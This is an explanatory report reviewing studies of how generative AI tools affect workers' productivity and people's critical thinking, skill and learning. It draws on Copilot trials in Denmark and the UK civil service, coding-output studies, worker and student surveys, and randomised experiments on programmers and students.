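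Workers spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly. That is a rise in measured productivity, but only for one activity, and the logs don't record whether the replies were as good.

Time in meetings, time in Word and the total number of documents that workers completed did not change, but documents that several people worked on took regular users about nine days instead of 12. The researchers suggest that people changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they handled their inbox. Shortening a meeting needs everyone's agreement, and most of these workers had few colleagues with Copilot. Copilot might also have saved time on each document or meeting without reducing the total time, if people responded by doing more of that work. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper published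 by Microsoft, raises this possibility for meetings and reports that people with Copilot created slightly more documents and read their colleagues' documents more often.

It is hard to tell from the logs how workers used the time they saved. Regular users gained about four hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without Outlook activity. That increase is almost inevitable when people spend less time on email, and a worker could use such a block for careful analysis or for something unrelated to work. Among everyone given access, time spent on email outside working hours fell by 0.3 hours a week, nearly a quarter of the total reduction, so workers probably gained at least some free time in the evening.

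### Minutes saved in the UK civil service

UK civil servants tested the same assistant in late 2024 and reported larger savings. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations had Copilot for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a 7.5-hour working day. The trial had no comparison group. Staff chose from ranges of minutes, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range but counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

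Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they were more likely to use Copilot than licence holders as a whole. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders did not open it in a typical month. If nobody who skipped the survey saved any time, the average saving would fall to about nine minutes a day. The true figure is probably between nine and 26 minutes, if respondents judged their savings correctly.

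For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 users and a comparison group. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that the department's staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day between October 2024 and March 2025. This evidence again comes from staff surveys, but a comparison group makes it easier to separate Copilot's effect from other changes at work.

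*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) asked more detailed questions. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers, and asked everyone to keep a diary for a week. Staff recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would otherwise have done the task at all.

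The answers to the last two questions change the results a great deal. If someone made an image in half an hour that would have taken two hours by hand, the diary first showed a saving of an hour and a half. If they threw the image away, or had made it only because they had Copilot, the department counted a loss of half an hour instead.

| Task | Hours saved, as first reported | After removing unused and extra work |
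|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by how often it appears in the 300 diaries gives a rough total of the time each person saved that week. The total is 4.6 hours using the savings first reported, and about two hours after both corrections. Two hours a week is about 24 minutes a day, close to the cross-government figure. The first total counts extra work in full and the second counts it as worthless, so if staff estimated their time accurately, their actual gain should lie between the two.

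Timed tasks give some reason to doubt the estimates. The department timed 11 people on short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, and their summaries were better. Diarists had reported large savings on data analysis, but the Copilot users took 25 minutes to analyse data in Excel, compared with 21 for the others, and their work was less accurate. They made slides eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

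The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, but it said that measuring this was not a main aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on the question. The finding therefore doesn't show that productivity stayed the same. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement, but the department asked only six of them.

### From code written to software released

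Programming leaves better records than most office work because shared code repositories store every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

This is a far larger effect than anything in the Danish or British data, and the stable share of reversals is some evidence that developers were not rushing out faulty code. But developers knew that the firm wanted twice as much, and they could produce more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. A stable share also means twice as many reversals in total, so a team that used to reverse two changes out of 100 would now reverse four out of 200. A firm will usually reverse a change that breaks something,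 but may leave one that is merely clumsy or unnecessary.

MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A gain can shrink this much simply because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a feature takes 10 days from idea to release, with 3.5 days spent on coding and the rest on design, review, testing and waiting for decisions. A rise of 180% means coding 2.8 times as fast, which cuts coding time to 1.25 days. The feature now takes 7.75 days, so the team can release about 29% more in the same time.

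Queues have a similar effect. A team's developers might write ten changes a week, while its reviewers can check up to 13. If AI raises the number written to 28, the team can release only 13, a rise of 30%, and another 15 join the queue each week. Even faster coding would not increase releases unless reviews also sped up. Extra releases can also be worth less than earlier ones, for example if they contain features that few people wanted. This would fit the download figures.

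METR's analysis of its own staff's coding sessions in January 2026 estimated gains of about 1.5x to 13x for seven people. These estimates overstate the overall gain, partly because the analysis measured only the step where AI helps most. The researcher had an AI model estimate, from records of 5,305 Claude Code sessions, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. The researcher then divided that time by the time staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

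Both halves of the calculation are uncertain. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and usually higher, partly because staff specialise and would have done their own tasks faster than a generic engineer. The count of ten-minute periods leaves out any longer stretch that someone spent reading code without typing. When several staff estimated their own speed gains for a few days, every estimate was lower than the calculated figure, whereas people in METR's earlier experiment had overestimated the benefit of AI.

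The sessions also contained work that nobody would otherwise have done. In a small sample from one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the time the tasks were estimated to take without AI. If that work had no value, a time saving of 4x would mean only about 2.1 times as much useful work.

Time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up reduces the overall gain further. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at 4x speed and four hours in meetings at normal speed. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 20 hours (16 + 4), so the gain is 2.5x. But this assumes that the researcher needed four times as much code. If the job required only the code that used to take four hours, the coding now takes one hour, the day's work takes five hours instead of eight, and the gain is 1.6x.

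The person with the highest figure in METR's analysis kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the others mostly ran one or slightly more. Running agents in parallel may produce a real speedup that METR's experiments missed, because developers in those experiments did one task at a time. It may also lead people to complete more low-value tasks.

### Where a saved hour can go

A worker who saves an hour can use it to produce more, do the work better, check the AI's output, take on extra tasks or rest. None of the records in these studies can show all five uses.

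| Use of the saved hour | Where it would show | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|
| More output | Counts of documents, emails, code changes or releases | Payroll hours |
| Better quality | Blind marking; partly in reversals of code | Email logs and simple counts |
| Checking AI output | Diaries and fully timed tasks | Pay and counts of output |
| Extra low-value work | Diaries that ask whether a task is new; partly in downloads | Simple counts, which treat it as a gain |
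| Rest | Partly in logs of evening email | Payroll hours, unless people go home early |

In Denmark, 85% of the users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks, and about 30% said they spent it on the same tasks. Only 7% mentioned extra breaks, and 6% mentioned leisure. People could give more than one answer, and the percentages are shares of people, so they don't show how the saved time was divided. "Other tasks" could also include work as different as a neglected project and checking a chatbot's figures.

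Extra output is the easiest use of saved time to count, but the counts are usually of intermediate products such as pull requests, which can double in number without customers noticing. Company accounts would show whether a firm sold more, and national statistics would show whether the economy produced more per hour, but in both it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same year.

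Measuring quality usually requires a human judge. In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, as Markson notes, 73% of users reported better work, but they were assessing themselves. The Department for Business and Trade used a much better method, having someone mark the timed tasks without knowing who had used Copilot, and found that quality rose for some tasks and fell for others. A worker who reaches the usual standard sooner may also either stop there or spend the extra time improving the document, and a count of finished documents would not capture that improvement.

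Time spent checking can offset part of the time saved without showing in the finished work. In the department's diaries, staff said that half of the emails they wrote with Copilot took less time to check than usual, but about 30% of presentations took longer.

Workers probably under-report how much of the time saved by AI they spend resting, especially where employers have started to expect more work from people with AI. Some civil servants did tell interviewers that they used the time for a lunchtime walk.

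## What users say about their understanding, skill, confidence and critical thinking

People who use generative AI are more confident that it makes them faster than that it improves their thinking. The 306 users in a mid-2025 Saudi survey by AlDakheel and colleagues rated seven effects of these tools. They rated speed highest, at an average of 4.04 out of 5, and critical thinking and confidence in decisions lowest, at 3.43 each.

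### Seven effects on one scale

| Effect of generative AI on | Average rating (1 to 5) | Users who answered 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of completing tasks | 4.04 | 71.6% |
| Understanding complex information | 3.83 | 64.4% |
| Improving skills | 3.76 | 60.8% |
| Creativity of ideas | 3.73 | 60.8% |
| Quality of output | 3.62 | 53.3% |
| Critical thinking | 3.43 | 44.8% |
| Confidence in decisions | 3.43 | 44.1% |

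The paper's methods section implies that a 3 meant no effect, in which case even the lowest averages show a slight perceived benefit. Under the labels in its results section, they show a moderate one. On either reading, the average user did not say that AI had harmed their critical thinking.

However, some users may well have said that AI harmed their critical thinking. More than half gave critical thinking a 3 or lower, and AlDakheel and colleagues don't report how many of them chose 1 or 2. The published figures are consistent with only about 1% of users seeing harm, but also with 46% seeing harm if everyone who saw a benefit saw a very large one.

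The paper gives no results for its separate item on harm from relying on AI. The closest substitute is a question that let respondents pick several concerns from a list. Among respondents with a bachelor's-level education, who made up about two-thirds of the sample, roughly 54% picked excessive reliance on AI and 47% picked a decline in personal skills. These worries are compatible with most users saying that AI improves their skills, because a person may have learned to write better emails with a chatbot and still worry about writing them without it in the future.

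The paper also states that 57.1% of participants had an overall score (the average of their seven ratings) of 4 or more. That cannot be right, because no more than half can have reached 4 if the median overall score was 3.71. The 57.1% is the average of the seven percentages in the table, which makes it the share of all ratings that were 4 or 5, not the share of people.

Users who rated one effect highly tended to rate the others highly too. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely a set of items agree, was 0.893 out of a possible 1. For seven items, that implies an average correlation of about 0.54 between pairs of items. AlDakheel and colleagues take this as a sign that the items form a reliable scale, but the scale may measure general enthusiasm, since somebody who likes ChatGPT can give it a 4 for everything without considering whether it has changed how they reason.

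Enthusiasm of that kind would raise all seven ratings, so it does not explain why speed scored 0.6 points higher than critical thinking. The order of the ratings is therefore more informative than their level. But the order may also reflect how easy each effect is to notice. Users can watch a summary appear in seconds, but they have no comparable sign that their reasoning has improved or worsened. Users may sometimes have rated critical thinking 3 because they couldn't tell whether it had changed.

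The survey is also weak evidence about AI use at work. About 45% of respondents were students, some of whom also had jobs, and 53% were 28 or younger. Students who said that AI helps with complex information may have meant textbook chapters rather than contracts or accounts. Only half of the users used AI for work, while 80% used it for personal purposes. The respondents were a convenience sample of people who chose to take part, and they do not represent Saudi users in general.

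### Students who feel faster than they feel discerning

A more recent survey found a similar gap between speed and judgement. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, analysed answers collected from 313 university students in China in July and August 2026. The students reported how their skills in using generative AI had changed since they first used it for their studies. While 89.1% agreed that they had become more efficient, 74.4% agreed that they had become better at evaluating the accuracy of its output. The percentages for prompting (83.1%) and handling complex tasks (78.6%) fell in between.

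Both main figures are high, and the average gap was only a third of a point on a five-point scale, though it was too consistent to be due to chance. The students also rated their growth rather than their ability, so a student who could already spot a bad source in the first week would truthfully report little improvement. The tools also got better over the period, as two of the 18 students interviewed pointed out, so some of the extra efficiency may not come from the students' skills.

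Far more students said that they check AI output (91.6%) than felt they had become better at judging it. The interviews suggest how someone can check regularly and remain unsure. One student checked whether different AI answers agreed, which fails when the answers share a mistake. Another accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar point of tax law and concluded that you can only judge an answer if you know the field. A third looked up data and citations in authoritative sources but said "my judgment is not yet that strong".

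When the researchers asked which areas of academic work had improved, students chose conceptual understanding most often, at 65.8%. Yet 74.7% said their assignment grades had improved, and only 61.4% said their examination grades had. One interviewee attributed this to restrictions on using AI in examinations. This gap would be expected if the tools improved students' work more than their knowledge, but it is only weak evidence of that because the researchers did not see any grades or test anyone.

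Several students described thinking less for themselves when they used AI. One said of the intermediate steps in a problem that "I may skip those steps directly", leaving less of their own reasoning. Two others linked deadlines to thinking less independently or relying more on AI. One student had learned a lot by questioning a chatbot step by step, but also felt they had become lazier.

### When knowledge workers say they think critically

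In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked people about their critical thinking in specific pieces of work, which is easier to answer than a general question that refers to nothing in particular. The 319 participants all used generative AI for their jobs at least once a week and were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of these participants, 97% used ChatGPT and 72% were under 35. Six of the seven researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

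Respondents spent an average of 43 minutes on the survey and received £10. Each described three real tasks, ideally one where they had used AI to create something, one where they had used it to find or work with information, and one where they had asked it for advice. The researchers removed vague and duplicate answers, which left 936 examples. In one, a nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for patients newly diagnosed with diabetes, then compared it with the hospital's guidelines.

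The researchers defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of what students should learn to do. It has six parts: recalling facts, understanding ideas, applying them to new problems, breaking a problem into its components, combining ideas, and evaluating the result. Lau and colleagues adapted a narrower definition, which is about deciding what to believe or do. Under Bloom's taxonomy, a worker who no longer has to remember a date is putting less effort into one part of critical thinking.

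Respondents first said whether they had done any critical thinking for each task, and they said yes for 59% of the tasks. They had already seen examples of what would count, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. These examples helped them understand the question but may also have encouraged them to say yes.

They then rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5: in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate what the AI produced. Lee and colleagues used a statistical model to relate these ratings to the yes-or-no answers, while accounting for age, gender, type of task and several other things. The results are in odds, meaning the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no:

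- One more point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that a person reported critical thinking.
- One more point of confidence in oneself raised the odds by about 30%.
- One more point of confidence in evaluating the output raised them by about 36%.

For someone with a 60% chance of saying yes, halving the odds would reduce the chance to 43%, and raising them by 30% would increase it to 66%. The link with confidence in AI is by far the best established, while the other two are only just statistically significant. People who tend to reflect on their work were also more likely to report critical thinking with AI, which suggests that they carry an existing habit into their use of AI.

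A person's general trust in AI made no detectable difference. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking*, conclude from these results that the effect of confidence on critical thinking depends on what a person is confident about. That fits the pattern, but "effect" is too strong a word, because Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation.

The pattern could arise even if confidence had no effect on thinking. People probably trust AI most with easy and unimportant work, which needs little thought anyway. Fifty-five respondents said that a task was too trivial for critical thinking. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew that it could, and "just never thought about it". The statistical model grouped tasks into creation, information and advice, but did not separate hard tasks from easy ones, or legal letters from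 social media posts.

Confidence in the tool can also come from earlier checking. A worker who carefully reviewed the first 20 summaries and found them accurate may only glance at the 21st. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the summaries are wrong. The survey did not measure the accuracy of any output, so it can't distinguish people who trusted a reliable tool from people who trusted an unreliable one. Self-confidence has the same problem, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because people who feel sure of their own ability are not always the most able.

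Some people had reasons for not thinking critically that have little to do with confidence. Lack of time was mentioned by 44 respondents. One of them, a sales representative with a daily quota, used AI to save time and did not "have much room to ponder over the result". Another 58 found it hard to judge the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject. Eleven said critical thinking was not part of their job. One of these wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left the checking to colleagues, so the team may have thought carefully about the text even though the respondent had not.

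### From producing to checking

Lee and colleagues also asked how much effort each of the six activities took with AI, compared with doing the same task without it. Respondents could skip activities that did not apply. These are the shares of the remaining examples:

| Activity | Less effort | About the same | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Understanding ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
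| Applying them to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Combining ideas | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

People were three to four times as likely to report extra effort for evaluation as for any other activity. Lee and colleagues group the reasons people gave in their comments into three shifts: from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into the work, and from carrying out a task to overseeing it.

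On the first of these shifts, 111 respondents said that AI made information easier to find, while 56 mentioned the work of verifying it. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws found that it "tends to make up information" to support whatever case one is making, and that checking took valuable time. Fitting an answer into existing work can cancel out the effort saved. One person had to alter generated code so much to match their own that it was more effort "than just doing it myself in the end".

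Overseeing the AI involves deciding what to ask for and noticing what is missing. A teacher who wanted a picture for a lesson on handwashing saw that the first attempt had no soap dispensers, thought about what the picture needed to show, and changed the request. This took judgement, though of a different kind from drawing the picture. Others got stuck at this point. One respondent's colleagues disliked a document that ChatGPT had helped write, but the respondent did not know how to improve it.

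*Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, a 2026 paper on designing AI that helps people think, interprets these findings as critical thinking moving to other parts of the work instead of disappearing. The comments support that reading, but most examples were rated as taking less effort with AI than without, even for evaluation. So checking has become a larger share of the remaining effort, mainly because the effort spent on everything else has fallen further. Nothing in the survey shows that the new checking makes up for the thinking people no longer do.

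The November 2026 Gallup findings seem to contradict these ratings, since most of the frequent users Kemp describes reported no change in mental effort. This is most likely because Lee and colleagues asked about single tasks for which respondents had chosen to use AI, whereas Gallup's question about work since adopting it also covers meetings, phone calls and everything else. A worker who finds it easier to draft a report may spend the time saved on something just as demanding, so their total effort over the day stays the same.

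### Why less effort does not show less ability

Suppose a worker has to find out why customers are complaining, and says that analysing the complaints took less effort with a chatbot. Lee and colleagues list four things that such an answer could mean:

- The worker thought about the complaints as much as before, with help. The chatbot might have sorted them by subject first.
- The worker handed the analysis to the chatbot.
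- The worker did less critical thinking overall.
- The worker meant that the job as a whole was easier, and did not consider the analysis separately.

The researchers noticed the last of these in respondents' comments, particularly when people were satisfied with the AI's output. Only handing over the analysis or doing less of it would mean that the worker thought less, and neither would show that the worker had become less able to analyse complaints alone.

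Effort is a poor measure of ability because it falls as people get better at something. An experienced accountant reads a balance sheet with less effort than a trainee and understands more of it. A respondent who reports putting a lot of effort into evaluating an answer may be thorough or may be struggling to understand it.

How a person uses the output is no better a guide to their thinking. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI draft unchanged may have considered it carefully and seen no need to edit it. This is why they asked people about their thinking instead of comparing drafts with final versions. Only tests without AI, ideally before and after a period of use, could show a loss of ability.

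There is still a reasonable argument for worrying about the long term, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. She observed that automation takes over routine cases and leaves people to handle the exceptions, for which they are then out of practice. Lee and colleagues think that the same could happen to office workers who think critically only when the stakes are high. Some of Anthropic's engineers had this fear about their own coding. In Lee and colleagues' survey, only 13 of the 319 respondents mentioned developing their skills as a reason for thinking critically about AI output. One of them made sure to understand each piece of code well enough to "do it by myself next time". If most people do not use AI in this way, they may get less practice than they used to, but the survey does not show whether their skills decline.

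Researchers have not settled which kinds of AI output and interaction cause changes in critical thinking. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, describes tests of this question as still in progress.

### AI use and critical-thinking scores

One widely discussed survey, *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), did try to score people's critical thinking. It reports that people who used AI tools more had lower scores and did more cognitive offloading. The 666 participants lived in the UK and mostly found the survey through social media. The journal received the paper in October 2024, so the answers predate the coding agents and many of the models that people use now.

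In this study, "AI tools" includes virtual assistants and recommendation systems as well as chatbots, and interviewees also talked about search engines. In the questionnaire, participants reported how often they used such tools and relied on them for information and decisions. The questions on offloading covered using digital devices to remember things and solve problems. Most answers were on a six-point scale, from "never" to "always" or from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

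The critical-thinking section of Gerlich's questionnaire mixed people's ratings of themselves with items from the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test of skills such as analysing arguments and judging probabilities. The full Halpern test has 50 items and Gerlich's entire questionnaire had 23, so it can have included only a small part of the test, and its scores are not comparable with those from the full version. Lau and colleagues also object that general tests of this kind predate generative AI and don't measure some of the skills its users need, such as noticing that a fluent answer is false.

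The paper gives two sets of correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative correlation means that people who score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other.

| | In the full table of correlations | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

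Gerlich presents the second set as a summary of the same relationships, although every number is different. The correlation between AI use and critical-thinking scores is negative in both sets, but −0.49 means that AI use accounts for about 24% of the variation in scores, while −0.68 would mean 46%.

The relationship also looks weaker in other figures than in the paper's conclusions. One of Gerlich's statistical models predicted critical-thinking scores from AI use, education and other answers, and it explained 37% of the variation between people. This fell to 12% in cross-validation, which tests a model on people whose answers were not used to fit it.

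In September 2025 the journal published a correction by Gerlich, because one of the paper's tables was an accidental copy of another. Gerlich states that the conclusions are unaffected. The replacement table covers how often people do activities that require deep thought, but its first figures for education and gender still match those in the table on critical-thinking scores, apart from rounding. Two different measures are very unlikely to produce the same figures, so an error probably remains. It seems to be in the critical-thinking table, whose figures imply that education accounts for more than 80% of the differences in scores. The correlation of 0.34 between education and critical-thinking scores that Gerlich reports elsewhere implies about 12%.

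In one of the study's best-known findings, participants aged 17 to 25 used AI tools and offloaded the most and had the lowest critical-thinking scores, while those aged 46 and over used AI tools and offloaded the least and had the highest scores. Education, rather than AI use, may explain some of this difference, because many people under 25 have not finished their education and people with more education scored higher. The older participants were also probably unlike most people their age, since nearly half of all participants had a doctorate and 22% were in top management.

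Age may explain part of the main result. If young people use more AI and also score lower for unrelated reasons, AI use and low scores will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Gerlich's main regression, a method for separating the influence of several factors, is supposed to control for demographic differences, but its published list of factors includes education and not age.

Self-rating is another problem. People described their AI use, their offloading and part of their critical thinking in the same questionnaire, so their general view of themselves could affect all three. Someone who feels they have become mentally lazy may report relying heavily on AI and also rate their reasoning poorly. In one of the study's 50 interviews, a participant said, "It's like I'm losing my ability to think critically." That is good evidence that the participant was worried, and people may be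 right about themselves. But the workers who misjudged their own speed with AI were judging something far easier to observe than critical thinking.

Gerlich attributes the link between AI use and lower critical thinking scores mainly to offloading. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association runs through a third factor, 60% of the link ran through offloading (0.25 of a total of 0.42). This calculation rests on the assumption that using AI leads people to offload more, which leads them to think less critically. It cannot test that order, because everyone answered all the questions at the same time. The answers would look much the same if people who dislike or struggle with analysis were quicker to offload it, and so used AI more. AI use and offloading also had a correlation of 0.89, so the two sets of questions may largely measure the same habit of reaching for a device.

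## Experiments on what people understand and can do afterwards

To find out whether using AI leaves people knowing less, which surveys can't show, researchers let a random half of participants use it, then take it away and test everyone. The results are mixed. Software engineers who learned a new programming tool with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who learned without one. But undergraduates who were allowed to use ChatGPT while studying an unfamiliar topic scored about 7 points higher than those who weren't, and kept most of that gain a week later. The effect seems to depend largely on which part of the work the AI takes over.

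### The effort that builds memory

Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for kinds of effort that slow people down while they study but help them remember. Testing yourself on a chapter is harder than rereading it, for example, and usually works better. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, reasons from this that if an AI tool does the core mental work, learners put less effort into getting the material into memory and should remember less of it later.

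People lose nothing by handing a chatbot work that doesn't teach them anything, such as formatting references, but the same request can also hand over work they would have learned from.

Earlier research on offloading also suggests the loss is avoidable. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues with 172 participants each. Offloading improved people's task performance but worsened their results on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance and had to offload anyway, the loss almost disappeared. What people are trying to remember may therefore matter as much as the tool.

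### Programmers and their code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on adults learning a job skill. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that handle several jobs at once. After a warm-up, they had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

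According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group scored 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, although a chart in the summary puts the second figure nearer 65%. Anthropic calls this "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

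The gap was largest on debugging. Participants without AI ran into more errors than the AI group, including errors with the Trio concepts covered in the quiz, and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin suspect that this practice taught them to debug. Some participants in the AI group also saved less time than one would expect because they spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant.

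Participants knew that a quiz was coming. In the experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, such a warning almost eliminated the harm from offloading. It did not do so here, perhaps because the researchers also encouraged everyone to work as fast as possible, as many workplaces do.

The quiz came minutes after the task, so it measured what people had learned in one sitting, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't show how their skills would develop over time. Anthropic also notes that its earlier finding that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80% came from work people already knew how to do, so AI could speed up the use of established skills and still slow the learning of new ones. The result is slightly more credible because Anthropic sells a coding assistant and publishing it goes against the company's commercial interest.

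Two later experiments tested whether people understand the code they have just produced. Oertel and colleagues had 35 students, academics and developers solve one short Java task alone and another with a chatbot, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B. Participants had no warning that they would need to understand the code later. The researchers then secretly planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen. Participants worked 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in code they had written alone than in code they had generated with the chatbot.

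Participants programmed significantly faster with the chatbot, but their slower checking later offset some of the time saved. Oertel and colleagues argue that the time lost later can exceed the time saved. Surveys that ask workers how many hours AI saved them that week will miss any time lost after the survey.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group used a coding agent, running on GPT-4.1, that edited their files directly. The other used a deliberately limited chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write most of the code themselves.

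The agent group was faster and more accurate, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for. Weak programmers using the agent submitted pages as good as those of strong programmers but understood them less, so a manager could not have told the two apart by the finished page alone.

All the students then had 20 minutes to add features using only the limited chatbot. The agent group did slightly better because they started from better code. Among students whose first pages were equally good, the agent group did worse. This last comparison is the weakest part of the study, because a student who built a good page with the limited chatbot was probably a better programmer than one who built an equally good page with an agent, and a short background quiz can only partly correct for that.

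Some studies of programmers find no loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite one experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension, and another with 15 in which GitHub Copilot improved participants' performance but did not change their understanding of the code. Both experiments are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Practice with a chatbot that gives answers

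*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the largest classroom experiment of this kind, which included nearly a thousand students in about 50 mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

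The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three forms of practice. One group had only notes and textbooks. Another also had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. The last had a tutor version of the same model, with the correct solutions and common mistakes in its instructions, which gave hints and withheld the answer. Adding the estimated effects to the average for students without AI gives these scores:

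| Group | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, a fall of about 5 points, with a margin of error from 1 to 10. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised with a textbook.

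The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* concludes that students did badly on the exam mainly because they had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. To check whether its mistakes explained the exam results, the researchers compared problems on which it made many errors with problems on which it made few. Its faulty reasoning badly hurt practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. If the paper's conclusion is right, a more accurate model would not remove the problem, and might tempt students to rely on it more.

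A series of experiments with GPT-5 supports this, because the assistant had the correct solutions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 US adults online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions, some with the assistant and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, which people could skip without penalty.

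| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who could not solve at least three of the early problems, but people with AI could pass that check by asking it for the answers, so only 6 of the 191 people with AI were excluded, compared with 43 of the 163 without it. The second experiment fixed this problem by giving everyone a short test before the assistant appeared. The gap in scores shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance, though it was clear again in the reading experiment.

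Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. A simpler explanation is that the group without AI was better practised, having just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand. People who had suddenly lost a helpful tool may also have been annoyed, and they had little reason to persist because their pay did not depend on correct answers. Nobody tested the participants again the next day, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

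It is debatable how far these findings apply to jobs. Microsoft's (2025) review of evidence from formal education distinguishes the needs of schools from those of industry, where the early interest in these tools was in productivity. A school sets a fraction problem to teach fractions, and nobody needs the answer, whereas an employer who asks for a report needs it and may not care whether the employee could have written it alone.

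The school results apply best to people who are still learning their job, and to work that somebody has to check. A professional with 20 years' experience has already done the practice that the students skipped. Speaking to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani worried that people who rely on the tools won't "build those fundamental skills" they need to use them well. The Turkish experiment also resembled work in that practice scores counted towards final grades, so students benefited immediately from asking for the answer, as a junior analyst with a deadline would.

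### Summaries, web links and essays

Users in the Saudi survey rated understanding complex information second only to speed among the benefits of AI. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether AI helps people understand. In its seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, people learned about a topic either from a chatbot's summary or by following ordinary search results, then wrote advice for someone else.

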